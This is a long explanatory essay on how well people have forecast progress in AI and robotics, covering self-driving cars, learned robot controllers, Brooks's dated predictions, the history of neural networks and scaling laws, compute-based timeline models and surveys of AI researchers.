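Driving is the most expensive example of a skill that seemed almost automated. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best one got stuck after about seven. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007, six completed a course with traffic on a closed air base. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009.

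The cars made real progress early on, but in easy conditions. The desert had no pedestrians, and professional drivers made up most of the traffic on the base. Companies still announced dates for self-driving cars on public roads. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. In 2017 General Motors planned to launch robot taxis in large cities in 2019. All three companies missed their dates.

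*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 such forecasts, which Brooks collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true yet. His count is strict because he does not accept a taxi as self-driving if it can call a remote worker for help. Waymo has carried the public in the Phoenix suburbs with no one in the driver's seat since October 2020, and later expanded to several large cities. The companies' forecasts were therefore about four or five years too early for taxis in a few cities, and much further off for cars that could drive anywhere.

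By September 2026, Waymo's taxis were open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, up from an estimate of about 1,800 a year earlier. The fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), but that is only about 0.006% of the roughly 800 billion miles Americans drive in that time.

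### From 99% to 99.9999%

A car that completes 99% of its miles without a failure may seem nearly ready, but it fails once every 100 miles. At 99.9999% it fails once every million miles, so engineers have to make failures 10,000 times rarer. Suppose they halve the failure rate every year. Starting from a car that fails on every mile, they reach 99% after

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years,

and then need another

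log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 years

to reach 99.9999%. The second stage takes twice as long even though the engineers never slow down.

Developers of self-driving cars will probably make slower progress as the cars become more reliable, because failures become harder to find. In 10,000 miles of testing, a car that drives 99% of miles without a failure will fail about 100 times, which gives developers many failures to study. A car that drives 99.9999% of miles without a failure has only a 1% chance of failing even once over the same distance. To be 95% confident that a car has reached 99.9999%, developers need about 3 million miles without a failure, compared with about 300 miles for 99%.

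The remaining failures also have many different causes. If there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average, it will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Solving one kind removes only a thousandth of the problem.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 was one such situation. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the answers came late, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Small tests would probably have missed this problem, because the remote workers could easily handle a request from one car at one dark light.

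Remote workers have let Waymo start service before its cars could handle everything alone. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data on 33.3 million miles driven in the third quarter of 2026. Remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The cars had 201 collisions, including the lightest contact, or about one every 166,000 miles. By the measure used above, the cars drove 99.5% of miles without remote help and 99.9994% without a collision.

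### Robots that learn

The factory robots of the 1960s replayed recorded movements. A modern learned controller turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into motor commands. Developers often start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

These controllers still do badly on unfamiliar jobs with several steps. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tested four models, trained on 300 tasks, in simulated kitchens. On multi-step tasks absent from the training data, the best model succeeded 4.4% of the time and the worst 0.7%. In October, *OpenRUA* (2026) reported 28.1% on unseen tasks in the same benchmark using a different method. An AI agent writes a control program, watches what happens and revises it. The agent had no training on robot demonstrations for this, so general reasoning can make up for some of the missing data.

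Controllers have made more progress at operating unfamiliar robots. *OmniAct* (2026) tested a single controller on simulated robots it had never operated, and it succeeded in 63.0% of trials. It scored 64.7% on the kinds of task that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra also attempted, compared with 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Simulated results may not carry over to real homes, partly because controllers are sensitive to small physical changes. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or changing the starting positions usually harms performance more than changing the lighting or background.

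Measured success rates from real, unfamiliar homes are scarce. Rivière and Denain found that robots could fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had not seen before, but that developers had hardly tested other chores in such homes. Physical Intelligence trained its robots for each of the "Robot Olympics" challenges it attempted, which included spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan, and they succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots pick up varied items with over 99% reliability in warehouses, where companies can arrange everything around the machine.

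Laundry robots are now on sale, but they still need human help. Physical Intelligence and the startup Weave Robotics ran one at a commercial laundry that worked by itself 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026) reports that Weave's home version takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry. Remote specialists step in when it gets stuck, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

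Humanoid robots are further from general use than their running times suggest. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL uses them to plug in connectors and claims 99% reliability, but this is one job in a factory. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that companies' plans for humanoids in customers' homes all relied on remote operators. One chief executive has predicted that humanoids will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

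### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018. He has scored them every year since and plans to continue until 2050. In most, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. The table shows several about robots, cars and AI, with his latest assessments from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* where they apply.

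| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 or later | Waymo offered nearly this by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | 14 cities in September |
| A laboratory robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2025 or later | No convincing demonstration |
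| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | No demonstration by summer |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 or later | Nothing close to use |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

Brooks says he did well and was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His record on robots supports this, but he scores himself generously in two places. Language models are deep-learning systems, so they do not fit his phrase "beyond deep learning". He also does not count Waymo against his 2032 date, because remote workers help the cars and the app sometimes chooses where passengers get out. His 2018 wording did not mention remote help, and it is fairer to call that forecast about eight years too pessimistic.

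He wrote in January that Waymo's cars were thought to need help every few miles. The California figure is about 200 miles, which makes his objection much weaker. But that figure covers only stops and might leave out help given to a moving car.

"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than they look. Someone who predicted that nothing on Brooks's list would happen before 2100 would have been right about most of it so far. His dates are more useful where he also gave a latest year, as he did for dexterous hands.

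Brooks's main forecast for the next decade is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong training data, because it leaves out touch and force, which human hands depend on heavily. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American disagrees in part, saying that a robot can estimate force by using a wrist camera to track how its rubber fingers and the objects bend. This "works way better than I expected", the roboticist said. Cameras do not help much with tasks like reaching into a bag without looking, however, which is the kind of skill Brooks has in mind. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument, since his current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses.

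### What the paradox still predicts

The eight tasks from the 2016 survey give a rough test of Moravec's rule. Five need only a computer and three need a body, so there are 15 ways to pair a computer task with a physical one. The surveyed researchers correctly predicted which task AI would manage first in 5 of the 15 pairs. Someone who had read Moravec in 1988 and always picked the computer task would have been right in 14, and wrong only in expecting publishable mathematics before the running race.

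The popular version of the paradox, that the tasks people find hardest come first, is much less accurate, since it implies that new mathematics would have arrived before simple Python programs. Among the five computer tasks, the researchers' order was right for nine of the ten pairs, with the mathematics last. Human difficulty was therefore a good guide to the order of the computer tasks but a bad guide to whether they would come before physical ones. The eight tasks, whose outcomes are easy to date, are a small and selective sample, so Narayanan's objection that nobody has tested the paradox broadly still stands.

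Moravec's evolutionary explanation also fits the physical tasks poorly, because robots learned to run fast before they could fold clothes reliably. That order is better explained by how much data is available, how easily robots can practise and how serious a mistake would be. These factors also help explain why robots already deliver food and move goods around warehouses, while most robotic work that requires hands is still confined to laboratories.

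None of this shows when machines will be able to do the tasks that are hard for them now. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until the deep-learning breakthrough of about 2012, and he warns that robotics could see a similar breakthrough. The winning time in Beijing fell by more than two thirds in a single year.

AI researchers were still misjudging which tasks were hard in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) found that researchers expected robots to be able to wire a new house in 17 years. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By late 2026, AI systems were proving many publishable theorems, although people still chose most of the problems. As of February 2026, according to Rivière and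 Denain, no robot had even attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer.

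## When the method itself changes

Most forecasters start from the methods of their day and ask how far those methods can go. Hubert Dreyfus did this in 1965, and neural networks later did much of what he had thought digital computers could not. In 1963 Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes, gave two reasons why predictions about technology go wrong. People extend the past in a straight line although science tends to grow exponentially, so they expect too little. They also cannot foresee the "great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution", so they predict faster trains and dismiss airplanes as fanciful.

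Shannon had hoped for such a change in 1961, when he asked whether the next generation of experts could give computers "a real mutation". He wanted a machine that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities instead of ten-digit numbers. Yet in 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" over the next ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, the use of rules of thumb to search for solutions. He expected much less from simulated nerve networks unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough. Those networks had at most a few thousand cells, and he thought the brain had ten billion (it has about 86 billion). Neural networks eventually succeeded through calculus and faster computers rather than a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

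### The perceptron and its limit

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. It takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the brightness of points in a picture, and multiplies each by an adjustable weight. It then adds the results and a constant b, and answers 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0

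and 0 otherwise. After each example, the learning rule changes every weight:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − ŷ)xᵢ.

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ is the perceptron's answer, and η sets the size of the step. The rule changes b in the same way, as if its input were always 1. When the perceptron answers correctly, the weights stay the same. If it answers 0 when it should have answered 1, the rule raises the weights on the active inputs, and after the opposite mistake it lowers them. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gets every example right, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

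The US Navy paid for the work, and in July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". This forecast was based on a demonstration in which a program learned, after 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what perceptrons could not do in a 1969 book. The best-known example is exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

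- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all the conditions.

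A second layer removes the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 when only the "at least one" unit is on. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert called it an important problem to test "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to several layers] is sterile". A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says that funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing". The proof about single-layer perceptrons still holds, but the judgment about larger networks was wrong.

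### Backpropagation

To train a middle layer, a program has to work out how much each weight contributed to a mistake. With Rosenblatt's units it gets little information, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the answer at exactly 0 or 1. Backpropagation replaces the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve f, so that every small change in a weight slightly changes the output. The program then does the following for each example:

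1. It runs the network forward and records each unit's total input z and output a.
2. For the final unit, it calculates an error signal, δ = (ŷ − y) × f′(z), where f′ is the slope of the curve.
3. For each unit j in the layer before, it adds up the error signals of the units that j feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight: δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σ wⱼₖδₖ.
4. It changes the weight from unit i to unit j by −η × δⱼ × aᵢ.

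One backward pass computes which direction to adjust each weight, and it takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. Testing each weight separately in a network with 60 million weights would take 60 million forward passes.

Paul Werbos proposed training networks this way in the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. Companies were then buying expert systems, and few people outside the field expected neural networks to replace them. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert doubted that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones. Their doubt was reasonable, since symbolic programs that worked on small problems had failed on large ones, and networks with many layers remained hard to train for almost twenty years.

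Specialists also disagreed. In 1995, two researchers at Bell Labs bet each other dinners on the future of neural networks, and both lost. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked as well as they did. Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped invent a rival method, bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use networks like those of 1995.

### From image recognition to the transformer

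The 2012 image contest shows how badly a trend can mislead forecasters when the method changes. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses about each new photograph. The winner's five guesses missed the right label for 28.2% of photographs in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, the error rate would have fallen to about 23% in 2012 and 15% in 2015 or 2016.

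Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition with an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%. Their neural network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its main techniques, including backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. Someone who judged neural networks by their results in 2005 would have missed how much more they could do with larger data sets and faster chips.

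After 2012, researchers expected neural networks to keep improving at vision, speech and translation. For translation they mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. This made training slow, and information from early words tended to fade. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, replaced this design with the transformer.

A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the word "it" in "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the model compares the query for "it" with the key for every word. It converts the results into shares that add up to 1, then uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. If "trophy" gets a large share, much of its information passes to "it". For all words together, the calculation is

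softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the shares. During training the computer can process all the words of a text at the same time, which suits graphics chips.

"Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, described plans to apply it to images, audio and video but did not forecast a general-purpose assistant. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 could not have known about the transformer. Language models built on it wrote simple Python programs and history essays and answered open-ended questions three or four years before the median dates the researchers had forecast.

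### Scaling laws

Before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers were looking for new architectures to make progress. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, showed how much they could gain just by making transformers larger. They measured loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. When they increased size, data and training compute together, the loss L fell steadily with compute C:

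L ∝ C^−0.05.

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The loss falls slowly but very regularly, so a company could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

DeepMind revised the law in 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text. The constant 1.69 is the error that remains even with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion pieces of text, which gives a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion pieces of text, and the formula gives 1.94 for a similar amount of compute.

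Under the 2020 scaling law, the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model more than five times as large. Under the 2022 law, it was to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much data. A forecast of future model sizes based on the earlier law would have been too high within two years, even though both laws came from studies of transformers.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

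Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), drew a more general conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first but later holds them back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computing power for search or learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for instance, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

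If Sutton is right, a forecaster can know that the next method will make good use of more computing power, even without knowing what the method is. Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed image networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and had also chosen each network's structure and labeled its training examples. He called it “sleight of hand” to ignore this work, and he thought the cost of computing would make relying on more of it unsustainable.

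Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a textbook on neural networks, objected that Deep Blue relied on human knowledge as well as search. It examined about 200 million chess positions a second, but judged them using some 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature, which was critical in a 1997 game against Kasparov, concerned a rook behind a pawn that could capture another pawn. Nielsen guessed that a self-taught program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

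He also noticed that Sutton gave no timeline, which matters more for forecasting. Sutton wrote that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Someone who had accepted the lesson in 1975 could have been right about speech recognition without knowing when it would work well.

Brooks has so far been wrong about cost, because companies have been willing to pay for much larger training runs. His point about human work has held up better. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public data sets and public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from new ways to extract and filter text. Frontier models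 are vastly larger, so the proportions may differ for them.

People who accept the lesson do not agree on which method it favors. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) describes it as almost a biblical text among developers of large language models, who assume their own systems follow it. Sutton disagrees, and called these models a dead end in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025). In the interviewer's summary of his reasoning, the models cannot learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will fix this without a new architecture.

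### Dating AI by computing power

Some forecasters have tried to avoid guessing the method. They estimate how much computing the brain does, use that to estimate how much a machine would need, and then forecast the year when people will be able to afford that much.

Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought engineers understood best. In 1998 he calculated that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina was worth

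1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the human brain. He calculated that matching the retina would take about 10⁹ instructions per second, then multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

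In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by counting connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to be that fast by about 2020, and machines to pass for people in conversation by 2029, after several more years of work on software.

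Both men estimated the power needed to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy considered what it would take to train one. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took 10¹⁵ operations per second as a central estimate for the brain. A person lives through about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so learning as efficiently as a person would take about

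10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

At the other extreme, she estimated that all the animal brains in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to possibilities in between, based mainly on how much training a neural network of about the brain's size would need. The amount of training needed depends partly on how long the network must act before it receives feedback on its performance.

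Cotra then projected how much computing developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the economy. Her median forecast was around 2050.

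### What an error in the requirement costs

These estimates of the requirement seem far too uncertain to give a useful date, but exponential growth makes many of the errors less serious. If developers can afford A operations today, the requirement is R, and the affordable amount grows by a factor of g each year, the date arrives after

t = log(R/A) / log g years.

If g is 4, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by

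log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

The 200-fold difference between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates then amounts to less than four years. Even the 17 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lifetime and evolution estimates amount to only 28 years.

Fourfold annual growth could not last that long, however. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, the same budget buys only about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so spending would have to triple annually. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would become a $1 trillion one in a little over six years. An error in the estimated requirement matters little while spending grows this fast, but once spending stops growing, cheaper hardware alone would take more than eight years to make up a tenfold error.

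### How these forecasts compared with expert opinion

Moravec did better than McCarthy, who had thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Moravec was also about right on hardware. By 2025 a graphics card costing about $2,000 could do around 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 2020, $1,000 bought roughly a hundredth of the computing power he had expected, or less.

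Cotra's main success was to treat scaling as a serious route to advanced AI when most researchers did not. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, concludes that most of her disputed assumptions were right and that her critics were wrong. But it no longer considers her date plausible, and says current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. By 2022, Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040. Her original date was still about a decade earlier than the 2016 survey's median of 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task, although the two forecasts used different definitions.

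These forecasts were less accurate than expert opinion about particular abilities. The experts surveyed in 2016 at least put the computer-based tasks in nearly the right order. Forecasters can use computing power to estimate when machines will match a whole mind, but not which abilities will come first. In the late 1990s Moravec expected household robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040, with human reasoning coming last. Instead, computers were proving new theorems in 2026 while robots still had trouble with laundry.

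### How much better algorithms matter

The amount of compute a given ability requires also keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability C to training compute F:

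C = k × ln F + b.

The number k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each containing models of different sizes built by the same recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

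The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so more than half of that progress would have happened even if training runs had not grown. But the estimate is very uncertain. The newest LLaMA family gives a factor of 20, the two older ones give 4 or 5, and the full range is 1 to 50. The table shows how this affects a forecast in which affordable compute starts a million times below the requirement and grows fourfold a year.

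| Annual fall in the requirement | Years until it is affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 1.3-fold (halving every 2.5 years, in Cotra's range) | 8.3 |
| 6-fold (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 4.3 |
| 50-fold (their upper estimate) | 2.6 |

The rate of algorithmic progress can therefore matter as much as a very large error about the brain. This rate also depends on model size. If the two gains Patel and Han measured multiply, their small models became only about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Differences in the tests and models may also explain part of the gap.

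Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling study, are now at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, that compute tracks the frontier less closely than they expect, and that better algorithms produced a large part of the recent gains in capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a similar figure for the company's frontier models, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most"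 models.

Even the loss that scaling laws predict doesn't capture all of the progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the difference is 0.74, or about 16 months of average progress.

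Compute also matters in a way that the size of a training run does not show, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In the model, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37%, even with no extra researchers. The exponents are rough estimates, but if the model is even approximately right, a forecaster should count all of a company's computing power, including what it uses for experiments that never become products.

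### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that some of this uncertainty can never be removed. The core of his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, no one can predict the future course of history.

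The first premise is hard to deny for AI, where backpropagation and the transformer changed what machines could do. Popper supported the second by writing that “we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow”. Anyone who could have described backpropagation in full in 1960 would already have discovered it. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

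Popper showed that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but it doesn't follow that nobody can forecast when AI will reach some level, because such a forecast may not need that content. An insurance company can predict well how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, the overall rate of progress may be predictable if it comes from many separate discoveries. Popper himself accepted some social predictions, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

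How well this reply works depends on whether progress comes from many small discoveries or a few large ones. Suppose discoveries arrive independently at a steady average rate. If forecasters expect 100 small improvements in a decade, the actual number will be between about 80 and 120 in 95% of decades. If they expect two large ones, about one decade in seven will have none, and another one in seven will have four or more.

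Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps toward current language models. The last four are modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps between them are seven, five and two years, so human-level AI could still be near even if it needs another new method. However, the steps were chosen in hindsight, and the recent ones are arguably smaller than the early ones.

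The move to reasoning models directly tests whether an overall trend can continue through a change of method. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to capabilities up to September 2024, just before these models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Every model that advanced the frontier that year was a reasoning model, so the forecast would have been nearly right without any information about the new method.

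Over longer periods the error could be much larger. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend and found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change. The break is not certain, since the same procedure found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If it is real, a ten-year forecast from the earlier trend would predict about half as much progress as one from the later trend.

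## Asking experts and forecasters

Forecasters who distrust every formula for AI progress can ask people who know the field, or people who have predicted other things well. Most surveys of AI researchers ask for dates ten or more years away, so nobody can check the answers for a long time. Forecasting contests ask about the next few months or years, so their organizers soon find out who was right.

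### How three answers become one date

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. About 15% of them responded, 2,778 people in all. The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047.

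No respondent had to name that year. Each one gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Half of them said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues turned each person's three points into a complete curve, F(t), which gives the chance of HLMI within t years. They used a gamma distribution, in which the slope of the curve at time t is proportional to

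t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it in time. For each person, a program found the k and θ that minimized the squared differences between the curve and the stated probabilities.

In the group that gave dates, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma distribution with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. But a distribution with two parameters can't match every set of three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that matched all three answers, and the pooled result hardly changed.

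To pool the answers, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves of all n respondents:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The published date is the year in which P reaches 50%. Averaging the respondents' dates would have been useless, because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20 years.

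An older survey has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI specialists about a less demanding kind of HLMI, a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the same answers gave a median date of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for a 50% chance of such a machine.

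### How the wording changes the date

People expected HLMI much sooner when asked for dates than when asked for probabilities. The table compares the curve for the typical dates, calculated above, with the median answers from those Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities.

| Time from 2023 | Chance of HLMI implied by typical dates | Typical answer when asked for the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
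| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to two groups and asked each about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in different words. One group's pooled answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the other's implied an even chance within 34. Because the groups were random, the wording must explain nearly all of the difference. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

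Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Another 774 respondents estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be feasible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled date was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the estimates differ so much. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the FAOL group first considered surgeons, AI researchers and a job that would be among the last to be automated.

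| Pooled date for an even chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this does not explain the change, because researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. The shift suggests that researchers never had strong reasons for the 2060 date, since 14 months of news changed it so much.

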